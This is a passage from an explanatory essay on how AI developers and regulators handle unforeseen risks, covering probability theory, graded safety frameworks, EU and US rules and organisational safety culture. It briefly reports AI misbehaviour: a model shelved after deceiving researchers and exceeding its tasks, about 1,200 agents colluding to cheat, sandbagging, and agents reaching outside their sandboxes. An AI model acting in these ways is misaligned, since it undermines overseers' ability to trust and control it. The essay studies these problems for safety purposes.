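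One remedy is to add a catch-all hypothesis that covers everything not on the list, but it is hard to decide how likely it is. In 1970 the philosopher Abner Shimony suggested including a catch-all without giving it a probability. John Earman later discussed treating it as a reserve from which each new theory takes its share of probability, but he was dissatisfied with this, partly because later theories would get smaller and smaller shares. Wenmackers and Romeijn, like Shimony, avoid assigning the catch-all a definite probability. When someone thinks of a new hypothesis, their method separates it from the catch-all and keeps the probabilities of the old hypotheses in the same proportions to one another.

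In *Reverse Bayesianism*, the economists Karni and Vierø (2013) developed a similar rule for growing awareness, their term for discovering a new possible action or consequence, or a new link between the two. Suppose the clothes shop is considering what will cause its first serious complaint about the refund assistant, then learns about prompt injection and gives it a 20 per cent chance of being the cause.

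| Cause of the first serious complaint | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refund | 60% | 48% |
| Leaked address | 30% | 24% |
| Rude reply | 10% | 8% |
| Prompt injection | Not considered | 20% |

A wrong refund is still twice as likely as a leaked address. The rule determines how to reduce the old probabilities, but it does not determine the 20 per cent. Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2021), in *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence*, quote Karni and Vierø's admission that "our theory does not predict the probability of the new events". Chakravarty and colleagues add an assumption that determines more of the calculation, but the person still has to supply probabilities for the newly discovered outcomes.

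Keeping the old proportions isn't always sensible either. If the shop learns that its assistant is more polite when it recognises a test, it should trust its estimate for rude replies less, because that estimate came from tests. It may have no reason to change its estimate for leaked addresses, which came from access records. Chambers and Hayashi (2018) show in *Reverse Bayesianism*, a comment on Karni and Vierø's paper, that the model also allows people to reverse their preferences between available actions in any way when a new consequence appears, so it makes only weak predictions about what they will choose.

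Many philosophers conclude that there is no principled way to assign a probability to the catch-all. *The Nature of Awareness Growth* argues in reply that we can have evidence about a possibility without knowing what it is. Suppose someone who can think only of novels and poetry gets a wrapped book from a friend who loves experimental literature. They may have good reason to think it is neither, even if they can't say what else it might be. Similarly, a scientist who knows how many past theories have failed may doubt all the current ones.

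De Canson's reply fits the Good-Turing estimate well. The shop can put a 4.5 per cent chance on its next failure being of a kind it has never seen, without describing that kind. This works because the shop has a record of 400 failures from a fairly stable source, but that record is a poor guide once the shop connects the assistant to a new payment system. The catch-all can therefore have a reasonable probability in some cases, but the evidence tends to be weakest for new systems, where people most want a number.

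### Can a narrower system have a complete list?

One objection to the impossibility argument is that a developer could restrict the system until the list is finite. The clothes shop could replace the chatbot with a form that offers five reasons for a return and asks whether the customer has opened the parcel. Each order would then have ten possible combinations, and staff could check the rule for all ten in an afternoon.

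This works for what the form itself does. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini similarly distinguished a nuclear protection system, which might need only a few lines of code, from air traffic control, which involves many large systems working together. They thought it absurd to apply the same limits to both. Butler and Finelli also found that about 16 days of testing could establish extreme reliability for a system that receives one input a month, if engineers could test each input in a tenth of a second. But checking the form's ten combinations would not cover everything that could happen around it, such as a thief using a customer's account.

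The shop could instead keep the chatbot and limit what it can do. If separate payment code blocks any refund that would take the day's total above £5,000, nobody needs to list every trick that might persuade the chatbot to pay. The daily loss through refunds can't exceed £5,000 as long as the code works and there is no other route to the money. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) recommends making claims like this one, which are explicit about what they cover, because no system can be dependable in every respect and under all conditions.

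So the objection holds for a small system, or for a specific claim about a larger one, but not for a general-purpose assistant, because people want one precisely for uses that nobody has listed.

### Is an incomplete search false comfort?

If no risk register can be complete, a long one may do harm by making people feel safe. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) found that each red-teaming exercise it examined covered only a limited set of weaknesses. It also warns that, without proper reporting, red teaming could become a way to approve a product without revealing what testers found or what anyone fixed.

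This criticism is fair when a company announces that it has tested a model but doesn't say who searched, where they looked and what changed as a result. But the search itself can still be useful. Faults that cause frequent failures are usually easier to find, so fixing 58 faults out of 100 will often prevent far more than 58 per cent of failures. If those 58 caused 90 per cent of failures, for example, only a tenth would remain. The benefit would be smaller if the faults the red team concentrated on were rare in ordinary use, or if the rarest faults did the most harm.

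Whether the comfort is false also depends on what people do with it. The shop is better off if it fixes the faults and keeps its daily refund limit, but if it removes the limit because the risk register looks thorough, the search may have made it less safe. Littlewood and Strigini mention respected engineers who oppose putting probabilities on design faults because they consider it an invitation to self-delusion. Littlewood and Strigini themselves suggest stating how confident one is in each claim, along with the claim itself. Reporting "we found 58 faults and estimate that at least 42 remain" is more useful than reporting only the 58, though less comforting.

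### Can unknown unknowns justify any amount of caution?

Every option could have effects that nobody has thought of, including delaying the refund assistant or keeping the present system of overworked staff. Someone who opposes a release can always raise this possibility, but if it were enough to reject a plan, the shop would have to reject all its plans, including doing nothing.

The objection therefore holds unless there is evidence that one option is more likely to produce surprises than another, or that its surprises would do more harm. Suppose the shop is considering letting the assistant write product descriptions or make payments from the company's bank account. The shop may be equally unable to list everything that could go wrong with each job. But staff can correct a bad description in a minute, whereas the bank may be unable to recover a bad payment. The shop therefore has good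 reason to be more careful about the payments, even without a specific failure in mind.

The record of past surprises also affects the case for more testing, which is stronger if 18 of the testers' latest 400 failures were one-offs than if two were. But no statistical method can determine how much remaining risk is acceptable. Littlewood and Strigini treat this as a social and political decision, which people should make openly instead of stretching the technical evidence.

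Anyone who asks for a delay should say what would end it. The shop might let the assistant make payments once fewer than 1 per cent of failures in two successive rounds of testing are of a new kind and it has a limit that would keep the worst day's losses affordable. If no test result would be enough, more testing can't settle the disagreement, and the shop should discuss whether it wants the assistant to make payments at all.

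## What developers promise and regulators require

The largest AI developers have put in writing some of their decisions about how hard to search for risks and when to stop. These appear in safety frameworks, which are published policies on how a company finds, assesses and limits severe risks from its models. Companies promised to write these frameworks at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and lawmakers in Europe and the United States now refer to them in their rules. A framework shows what a company has committed to do, including whether it has promised to look for dangers it has not named.

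### Twelve frameworks, graded

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study for SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management, graded twelve frameworks against 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. On each criterion, a framework scored 0 per cent for not mentioning the subject, 10 for barely acknowledging it, 25 for partial treatment, 50 for moderate, 75 for detailed, 90 for excellent and 100 for exemplary. Tentative wording such as "we may consider" scored lower than a firm commitment such as "we will".

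The median score was 18 per cent overall and 16 per cent for risk identification, where OpenAI scored highest with 32 per cent. A company that adopted its rivals' best passage on every identification criterion would have scored 47 per cent, but it would have found almost nothing to use on finding new kinds of risk.

| What the framework should contain | Best score | The others |
|---|---|---|
| A classification of known risks | OpenAI, 63% | 43% or lower |
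| A process for finding new risk domains | 10% | Nine of the twelve companies scored 0% |
| Models of how a risk could lead to harm | Meta, 41% | 4% to 31% |
| Risk-aware habits in daily work | NVIDIA, 75% | Eight companies scored 10% or lower |
| Ways for staff to speak up safely | Anthropic and G42, 90% | Microsoft and xAI, 75%; OpenAI, 25% |
| An executive responsible for risk | Anthropic, 75% | Eight companies scored 0% |

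Amazon and the Emirati company G42 suggested that red teaming might reveal new risk domains, and NVIDIA said it might test for "emerging risks", but none of the twelve companies described a process for finding them. Meta did better on a separate criterion about monitoring after release, scoring 50 per cent for workshops that might identify new risks and 75 per cent for a way of adding them to its assessments. However, that second process starts only when a model can carry out an entire threat scenario, and a lesser danger may already have done harm by then.

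Most companies also scored low on risk culture. NVIDIA scored 75 per cent because it promised safety drills and interviews in which engineers describe early signs of trouble. Anthropic and xAI each scored 50 per cent, but Anthropic's score came from compulsory training in information security, a narrower subject. OpenAI had a whistleblower policy, but its framework did not promise to protect whistleblowers from retaliation.

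A company that scored zero may still be searching for unknown risks. Stelling and colleagues graded only the frameworks, so Anthropic got no credit for open-ended red teaming that it had described in 2022. A framework can also get credit for promises that the company doesn't keep. They note that xAI released Grok 4 without the accompanying report that its framework had promised. They also checked whether a framework described a process, not whether the process was good. Some of the grading was a matter of judgement, and the team had some ties to its subject. Siméon Campos, one of its members, also led the earlier paper that supplied the benchmark, and SaferAI had helped write G42's framework, which came third overall.

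Even so, a written promise has an advantage over private practice because outsiders can see when a company withdraws it. OpenAI's first framework, a 2023 beta, committed to searching for "unknown unknowns" and dedicated a workstream to new categories of risk. Stelling and colleagues pointed out that this commitment had disappeared, which they could do only because OpenAI had published it.

### What the companies' frameworks cover now

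Anthropic has replaced the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that Stelling and colleagues graded. The version that took effect on 8 July 2026 sets thresholds for four dangers: help with making known chemical or biological weapons, help with inventing new ones, sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily, and the automation of research. Anthropic must also publish a Risk Report every three to six months, including its criteria for choosing which catastrophic risks to assess. It said the first report focused on "a small number of particularly salient catastrophic risks". Other staff review each report for gaps in the analysis, and the company plans systematic studies of its models' behaviour. Either might reveal something new, but the policy's main sections do not commit Anthropic to looking for dangers beyond these four. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* welcomes the reports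 as a gain in transparency but notes that they still rely largely on what the company says about itself.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. To be added, a risk must meet five criteria. Someone must be able to identify a causal pathway to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The relevant ability must be measurable, there must be a plausible threat severe enough to qualify, the harm must be impossible without advanced AI, and it must be immediate or beyond remedy. An unknown unknown cannot meet the first criterion, because nobody can trace the causes of something they have not thought of. The framework also lists five areas that need further research, such as sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does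 badly on tests, but these are risks OpenAI has already identified. The company reviews its tracked list periodically and when it learns something significant, so a newly discovered risk can be added, but the framework does not make anyone responsible for discovering new risks.

In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it complies with European and Californian law. The document defines the risks it covers as including "foreseeable and material risks of severe harm", and a risk that nobody has foreseen does not easily fit that definition. OpenAI (2026) says its older framework remains the foundation of its approach, but *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August 2026 that the company was rewriting that older framework.

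Google DeepMind's framework named more risks than most. Version 3.0, the latest that Stelling and colleagues examined, included manipulation and a model's ability to reason about undermining human control, but it had no process for finding new risk domains. It was also vaguer about monitoring than its predecessor. Under version 2.0, monitoring would draw on attempted misuse, continued testing and updated threat models, while version 3.0 referred only to "post-market monitoring". This matters because monitoring is one of the few ways evidence of an unlisted danger could reach the people who maintain the list.

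### The European code

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such risk if it was trained with more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. Developers can meet these duties by following the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary Code of Practice published in 2025. The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, with enforcement starting a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

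Measure 2.1 of the Code requires companies that sign to assess four named risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also compile their own list of risks from five much broader types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and "society as a whole". When compiling this list, they must consider monitoring results, serious incidents and near misses.

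In practice, the wider exercise may add little. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the public summary of how the company follows the Code, describes a "holistic risk assessment process" that draws on staff, academics and governments. The process arrives at the same four categories that the Code already named. OpenAI may have considered many others and had good reasons to reject them, but the framework's section on identifying risks doesn't mention any.

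Measure 3.2 requires open-ended testing "with a view to identifying unexpected behaviours, capability boundaries, or emergent properties". This is the Code's clearest provision on unknown unknowns, but it applies to the analysis of risks that the company has already identified. Someone exploring how a model might help a hacker could find an unrelated fault, which the company would then have to consider when it next identified risks. But the Code does not require anyone to explore without starting from a named risk. It also excludes most everyday failures, such as the pharmacy chain's leaked prescription, because it covers only systemic risks, which must be specific to the most advanced models and have a significant impact on the European market.

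The incident rules are better suited to surprises because their deadlines depend on the harm, not its cause. A signatory has two days to report that its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property, the environment or people's rights. It must report a death even if nobody had imagined the failure behind it. A near miss alone doesn't trigger a deadline, but it can require the company to reassess its framework and update its report on the model to the EU's AI Office. When OpenAI first saw an agent using a message board, in May 2026, the discovery would probably not have triggered a deadline.

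Measure 8.3 commits signatories to promote "a healthy risk culture". Its examples of evidence include that "internal reporting channels are actively used and reports are acted upon appropriately", that staff say in anonymous surveys that they are comfortable raising concerns, and that the company does not retaliate against people who take concerns to the authorities. Signatories can choose other evidence. The experts whom the European Commission appointed to lead the drafting also recommended a dedicated channel for AI whistleblowers. They warned that nobody at the AI Office had the job of scanning the frontier of AI development, which means the regulator can miss new developments too.

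### American guidance and state laws

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes voluntary guidance for organisations that develop or use AI. Its AI Risk Management Framework (2023) deals with unknown risks more directly than the European code. NIST recommends having staff and procedures to track "existing, unanticipated, and emergent AI risks" (Measure 3.1), and procedures to respond to and recover from "a previously unknown risk" once someone identifies it (Manage 2.3). An organisation can follow the second recommendation before it knows what the risk will be, by deciding who would take charge, who could switch the system off and how staff would work without it.

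NIST's Generative AI Profile (2024) applies the framework to generative models. It lists 12 risks, including invented facts, privacy breaches and help with weapons, and acknowledges that others are still unknown. In July 2025 the White House, in its AI Action Plan, told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the framework, which would not affect the two provisions above. Following the guidance is optional, and organisations that say they follow it need not disclose how much time they spend looking for new risks.

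Some states have gone further with the largest developers. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish a framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. Stelling and colleagues add that a company can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, although it is unclear what would count as a violation. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets a 72-hour reporting deadline, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A similar Illinois law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers. The audits will begin in 2028.

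### Precautions that don't depend on naming the risk

Incident reports come after the harm. A developer can also take precautions beforehand that work, at least partly, against failures it has not imagined.

Developers can limit the harm from unforeseen failures by releasing a model in stages. Suppose a model will handle 10 million conversations a day, and in one out of every 100,000 it does something dangerous that nobody has thought of. A full release would lead to about 100 such conversations on the first day, while starting with 1 per cent of the traffic would lead to about one. Fewer people would encounter the failure before the developer could react, but a single case is much easier to overlook than a hundred. Early users may also differ from later ones, as vetted professionals differ from lonely teenagers, and they may not complain about a fault they enjoy, such as flattery. The first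 stage can be use within the company. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release.

A safety margin allows for error in an estimate. Under Measure 4.1 of the European code, the margin has to cover improvements in a model's abilities after the assessment, tests that failed to reveal everything it could do, and safeguards that people get around. OpenAI says it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. A company that does this doesn't need to predict which new technique will make its model better at hacking. But the margin applies only to risks already identified, so a margin for cyberattacks doesn't protect against a different problem, such as a model that flatters its users.

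Monitoring after release can catch a wider range of problems, but Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the company's computing needs. By November 2026 OpenAI was monitoring most uses of its models, including every internal use that involved tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. An automated monitor may still miss behaviour that its designers did not describe. The European code therefore also suggests relying on people outside the company, through user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, rewards for finding faults, and watching public forums. People can report that a chatbot is behaving oddly without knowing which category the problem belongs to.

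Rollback means returning to an earlier version of a model. In April 2025, OpenAI took about a day to restore the previous GPT-4o, and did so before it had a test for the flattery it was removing. Rollback works only if the developer has kept the earlier version ready and controls every copy of the new one. A company can't take back a model's parameters once it has published them for anyone to download. The Code's examples of staged access include withholding the parameters at first.

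All these precautions need people with time to look. Measure 8.2 requires signatories to provide staff, money, information and computing power that match the risks, but it doesn't reserve any of these for open-ended work. Without that, tests for named risks will probably use up the time before a launch, because those are the results an executive is waiting for. A developer with ten testers could give each of them one day a week with no assigned risk category. It could also bring in people who don't share its assumptions. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring from inside the company.

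Finally, someone must have the authority to stop work on a model. Ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50 per cent for explaining how they decide whether to proceed with a model, but seven scored 10 per cent or less for having anyone who can challenge management. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and the leadership decides, sometimes without consulting the group. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. At Anthropic, the chief executive decides together with the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. If these people can act only when a model crosses a listed threshold, they have no authority over an unlisted danger. OpenAI used a broader power after the attack on Hugging Face, when, according to EconoTimes, it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models.

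### The model OpenAI did not release

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). A Wall Street Journal report, summarised in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), attributes the decision to internal tests in which the model tried to deceive researchers and did things beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October and expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help.

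The decision shows that poor safety test results can stop a valuable product shortly before launch. In April 2025, by contrast, OpenAI released the new GPT-4o even though its testers had felt that the model was slightly off.

But it is weak evidence about unknown unknowns. Deception and exceeding instructions were familiar problems by September 2026, and OpenAI had good reason to test for them after the events of July. A model with a fault that no test covered would have passed. The company would have provided better evidence if it had cancelled a launch because experienced staff were uneasy but could not say why.

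One cancellation also doesn't show how strict OpenAI's release standards are. Without a published threshold, outsiders can't tell whether the standards are high or the model was unusually bad, and they don't know how many models with milder versions of the same faults have been released. OpenAI had also launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month, so it lost less money by holding back the successor than it would have if it had nothing new to sell.

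### The dispute over fixed lists

Supporters of fixed lists can point to GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached the company's critical level for cybersecurity. With suitable tools, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had defined this level in advance and tied it to safeguards, so reaching it triggered stronger protections before release. An auditor can check whether the company kept such a commitment by finding out whether it ran the tests, what the results were and whether the protections were in place. A promise to look for unknown risks is harder to audit, because a team that reports nothing may have searched thoroughly or hardly at all.

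Expertise is also scarce. A biologist who spends a month investigating oddities has a month less to study whether the model could help someone make a pathogen, which might kill far more people than any of the oddities. And where a company can be fined for breaking its own framework, its lawyers will prefer promises it can be sure of keeping.

Critics reply that a list also lets staff ignore risks that are not on it. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework and left it to other policies (*Updating our Preparedness Framework*). OpenAI brought the subject back a year later, as manipulation, in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which had to satisfy a European code that names manipulation, but described its approach as still "exploratory". The AI company Cohere excludes risks from autonomous AI because it considers the research methods immature. Rules like these select risks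 that people know how to measure, which are not necessarily the most harmful. Ziosi and colleagues argue more broadly that frontier AI safety practices often fit poorly with established risk management and may even undermine it.

Even a risk that appears on a list can be missed. OpenAI's 2025 framework mentions models "colluding with oversight models" (the ones that supervise them), and the European code includes "colluding" with other AI systems among 37 possible sources of risk. A year later, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents were helping each other cheat. OpenAI's phrase described a different kind of collusion, and the European code's was one item in a long appendix. Both stand out in hindsight, but neither seems to have led anyone at OpenAI to look for cooperation between agents in separate sandboxes. A longer list would not have helped unless someone had turned the relevant entry into a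 test.

The critics have the stronger case about what the lists leave out. An auditor cannot establish that a search found everything, but can still check how many days it took, who took part, what access they had and what happened to each of their reports. A developer could promise 20 days of unscripted testing before every major release, by people from outside the product team, with a written reply to each finding. The shortage of experts is a good reason to keep this effort small compared with the tests for biological weapons, but it does not justify making no commitment at all. Nearly all the frameworks lacked such a commitment when Stelling and colleagues graded them.

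## How an organisation notices what its process missed

Promising 20 days of unscripted testing achieves little if a tester sees something odd and decides not to mention it. People also run into failures outside tests, as when a call-centre worker reads a strange reply or an engineer finds an unfamiliar file in a log. How the organisation responds depends on its risk-aware culture, the shared habits that lead people to notice, report and act on signs of danger.

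This definition concerns what people do, so a company's statement of values is hardly evidence either way. Tracing what became of ten recent warnings is more informative. Someone has to notice the problem and speak up, a person with authority has to hear them, and the organisation has to act and then retain what it learned. If each of these five steps works 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others, only about a third of problems make it through all five. At the pharmacy chain, the call-centre worker noticed the leaked prescription and told her supervisor, but the warning went no further.

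### Noticing

People find it hard to notice a danger they have grown used to. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied this in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), about the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped through a booster rocket joint that rubber O-rings should have sealed. Engineers had first found gas damage to an O-ring after the shuttle's second flight, in 1981, although the design allowed for none. They investigated and concluded that the joint had enough safety margin, and flights continued. More damage followed, and it came to seem normal as shuttles kept returning safely. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. She found that engineers and managers had mostly followed NASA's rules and discussed the damage in official reviews, so an inspector looking for broken rules would have found little.

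The same thing could happen to a team that builds AI agents. Suppose an agent in a test opens a file outside its assigned folder. The team looks into it, finds no harm and makes a note. By the tenth time this happens, nobody makes a note. An engineer who joined that week might still find it alarming, which is a good reason to ask newcomers what surprises them.

People can also treat a near miss as a success. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked participants to assess the manager of an imaginary space mission. The manager made the same decisions in every version, but the mission either succeeded, failed, or avoided failure only by luck. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and well above the one whose mission failed. In another experiment, participants decided whether to drive a Mars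 rover through bad weather. Those who learned that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed were more willing to drive, although everyone had the same estimate of the chance of damage.

When nobody knows the size of a risk, a safe outcome is a reasonable ground for some extra confidence, but it is a mistake to count a narrow escape as a clean success. If the pharmacy's chatbot reveals a prescription in five of 10,000 conversations and nobody complains, a manager who counts only complaints will record no failures.

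Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin found a partial remedy using hurricane scenarios in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (2012). People took more precautions when they thought of an earlier escape as a disaster that almost happened than when they thought of it as a disaster that didn't happen. An incident form could therefore include a question about what would have happened with worse luck. Before a test, a team can also write down which results would make it stop, while those results would still seem strange.

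### Speaking

Someone who notices a problem may keep quiet for fear of looking foolish or being blamed. Amy Edmondson's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996) describes how she came across this effect while studying drug errors in eight units at two hospitals. Over six months, investigators collected data on errors from patients' charts and from staff, who also answered a questionnaire about leadership and teamwork. Edmondson expected the well-led units to make fewer errors, but they had more recorded errors. The recorded rates ranged from about 2 to 24 per 1,000 patient-days. A second researcher, who did not know the error rates, then interviewed staff and observed the units. Staff tended to talk openly about mistakes in the units with high rates and were more afraid of punishment in those with low rates.

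The most likely explanation is that staff in the well-led units revealed more of their errors. But the study covered only eight units and could not establish how many errors each one really made. It does show that a low count is ambiguous. An AI team that reports three problems in a quarter may be safer than one that reports 30, or it may just report fewer of the problems it has. A manager who praises low numbers will teach people to hide problems.

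Edmondson later studied psychological safety, a team's shared belief that its members can take interpersonal risks, such as admitting a mistake or asking a basic question. In *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (1999), she surveyed 51 teams at a manufacturing company. Teams with more psychological safety did more to learn, for example by discussing errors and asking for feedback, and teams that learned more performed better. The survey didn't follow the teams over time, so good performance may also have made people feel safe.

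Leaders can encourage people to speak by asking for bad news and thanking whoever brings it. People who could lose their jobs over a report will probably want a firmer guarantee. American pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics get one from the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976 for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA tried to collect reports itself in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could take away their licences. NASA removes names before it analyses the reports. If the FAA learns of a violation some other way, it won't fine the pilot or suspend the licence, provided that the violation was unintentional and involved no crime or accident, and that the pilot filed a report within ten days and had no recorded violation in the previous five years.

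More than two million reports have been filed, so the guarantee has evidently made many people more willing to report. The reports don't measure how often a problem occurs, because some people file them mainly to protect themselves and others never file any. An AI developer could use a similar arrangement, in which an outside body receives the reports and the company promises not to punish an engineer who mistakenly left a test connected to the internet and promptly reported it. The company should still exclude deliberate violations from this promise. Otherwise, a manager could knowingly skip a safety test and avoid punishment by reporting it.

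AI companies have sometimes discouraged employees from speaking up. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and that they risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the terms and said it had never taken back anyone's shares. The next month, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked for an anonymous way to raise concerns with a company's board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.

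### Being heard

A listener may not understand a warning. Government Communications' *The Mitigating 'Hidden' AI Risks Toolkit* (2025), a UK civil service guide, retells the story of a junior pilot who hinted several times that the plane was short of fuel. He was too deferential to say "emergency", the captain did not understand in time, and the plane crashed.

Even a clearly worded warning may fail if the people giving it can't prove the danger. On the night before Challenger's last flight, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended a delay. The forecast was far colder than for any earlier launch, and they feared that cold would stop the O-rings from sealing. NASA managers challenged their incomplete evidence, and Thiokol's managers withdrew the recommendation. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, later testified that they had been expected to prove that the launch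 was unsafe. People who suspect a new kind of danger can seldom prove it, because nobody has run the tests that would provide the proof.

An organisation can shift the burden of proof to whoever wants to go ahead, who must then answer any unresolved warning. It can also name someone outside the product team to receive reports, and let staff go straight to that person if a supervisor has not responded within two days. The call-centre worker would then have had a second way to report the problem. Her warning would also have been harder to misread if she had said what she wanted done, such as disconnecting the chatbot from the prescription records that afternoon.

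### Acting, and remembering

People who can stop a project face the consequences of the delay immediately but get no credit for preventing an accident. The decision to stop is easier when the pause is small and reversible. For example, if the pharmacy's duty manager can disconnect the chatbot from the records for four hours without asking anyone, a false alarm causes little disruption.

People also watch what happens to whoever reports a problem. In *Managing the Unexpected* (2001), Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe describe a sailor on the aircraft carrier Carl Vinson who reported losing a tool on the flight deck. A jet engine could have sucked in the tool, so officers sent all airborne aircraft to bases on land until the crew found it. The next day they commended the sailor at a ceremony on deck.

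An organisation may forget what it learned even after acting on a warning. The shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, killing another seven people, because foam from the fuel tank had damaged its wing. Foam had struck shuttles on many earlier flights without disaster, and the investigators reported similarities to the Challenger disaster.

Lessons may also fail to reach other organisations. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard, after its crew misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly escaped. United had warned its own pilots, but the TWA crew never heard about it. For the industry as a whole, the danger was an unknown known. The crash led to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, whose staff send alerts to the FAA and publish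 reports for everyone. AI testers also need to share near misses, since one environment problem contributed to incidents at both Anthropic and Meta.

A lesson is more likely to last if someone turns it into a test, a technical limit or a register entry with a named owner, because these remain after the people who remember the incident have left.

### High-reliability organisations and Sagan's objection

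In the 1980s, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power, where people ran hazardous systems with very few serious accidents. Perrow's theory suggests there would be more. Weick and Sutcliffe drew five principles from research on such high-reliability organisations.

| Principle | What people do | In a team that builds or deploys generative AI |
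|---|---|---|
| Preoccupation with failure | Treat a small error as a possible sign of a larger fault | Investigate an agent's unexplained attempt to get online, even though it failed, and search the logs for others |
| Reluctance to simplify | Keep looking after the first plausible explanation | Before filing an odd reply under "invented facts", check whether it has a different cause |
| Sensitivity to operations | Pay attention to what is happening on the front line | Have product managers read real conversations every week and sit with call-centre staff |
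| Commitment to resilience | Prepare to contain and recover from errors nobody foresaw | Rehearse switching the assistant off and processing refunds by hand |
| Deference to expertise | Let whoever knows most decide in a crisis, whatever their rank | Let a junior security engineer halt a test, and require answers to the engineer's questions before anyone restarts it |

Commitment to resilience is probably the most useful of these against unknown unknowns, because it doesn't require anyone to have predicted the failure. Reluctance to simplify would have helped the AuditBench agents, which misclassified a model's increasingly enthusiastic tone as sycophancy.

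One weakness in the evidence for the principles is that the researchers chose organisations that already had good records. It is therefore hard to tell how much the principles contributed to those records and whether organisations with worse records followed them too. A carrier's crew also repeats much the same operations thousands of times, whereas an AI developer may replace its main product every few months.

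The political scientist Scott Sagan raised a more serious objection in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He found a series of near misses in the history of American nuclear weapons, which people had every reason to handle carefully. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and raised a sabotage alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm. Pilots ran to nuclear-armed aircraft, and an officer had to drive onto the runway to stop them. A few days later, radar operators mistook a test tape for a missile launched from Cuba. In 1979 another tape, made for training, produced a false warning of a Soviet attack.

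Sagan argued that such organisations often hide near misses and repeat them. People fear blame, units protect their reputations, and secrecy keeps outsiders from checking. Staff may record a near miss as proof that the safeguards work. Extra safeguards can also cause accidents, as the alarm at Volk Field nearly did. AI companies have many of the same incentives. They also guard their reputations and secrets, and they write most of their own incident reports.

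Todd La Porte, one of the Berkeley researchers, replied that he and his colleagues had described how some organisations achieve remarkable records and never promised that accidents could be eliminated. Their defenders can add that none of the near misses Sagan described led to an accidental nuclear war, though Sagan attributes this partly to luck. The two positions are compatible. Good habits may well reduce errors, but an organisation's own account of its habits is poor evidence that it has them. It therefore makes sense to give outside investigators access to the original records, as OpenAI did for six days after the attack on Hugging Face.

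### A toolkit for organisations that adopt AI

Government Communications wrote its toolkit after introducing Assist, a generative AI tool for communications staff in more than 200 UK public organisations. The toolkit covers "hidden" risks, which are unintended consequences that go unnoticed until they become obvious problems. One example, which no test of the model would uncover, is a manager who cuts a team because he assumes that AI will do the work, while the remaining staff are too afraid to tell him that it can't.

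The toolkit sorts these risks into six categories, each with questions to prompt discussion. Here is one question from each, reworded, with an answer the clothes shop might give.

| Category | Question | Possible answer for the refund assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Quality assurance | Could time pressure stop people from checking the output? | The employee who approves large refunds has 40 seconds for each |
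| Task-tool mismatch | Could people use the tool for things it wasn't designed to do? | Customers ask whether a coat is safe for a child with an allergy |
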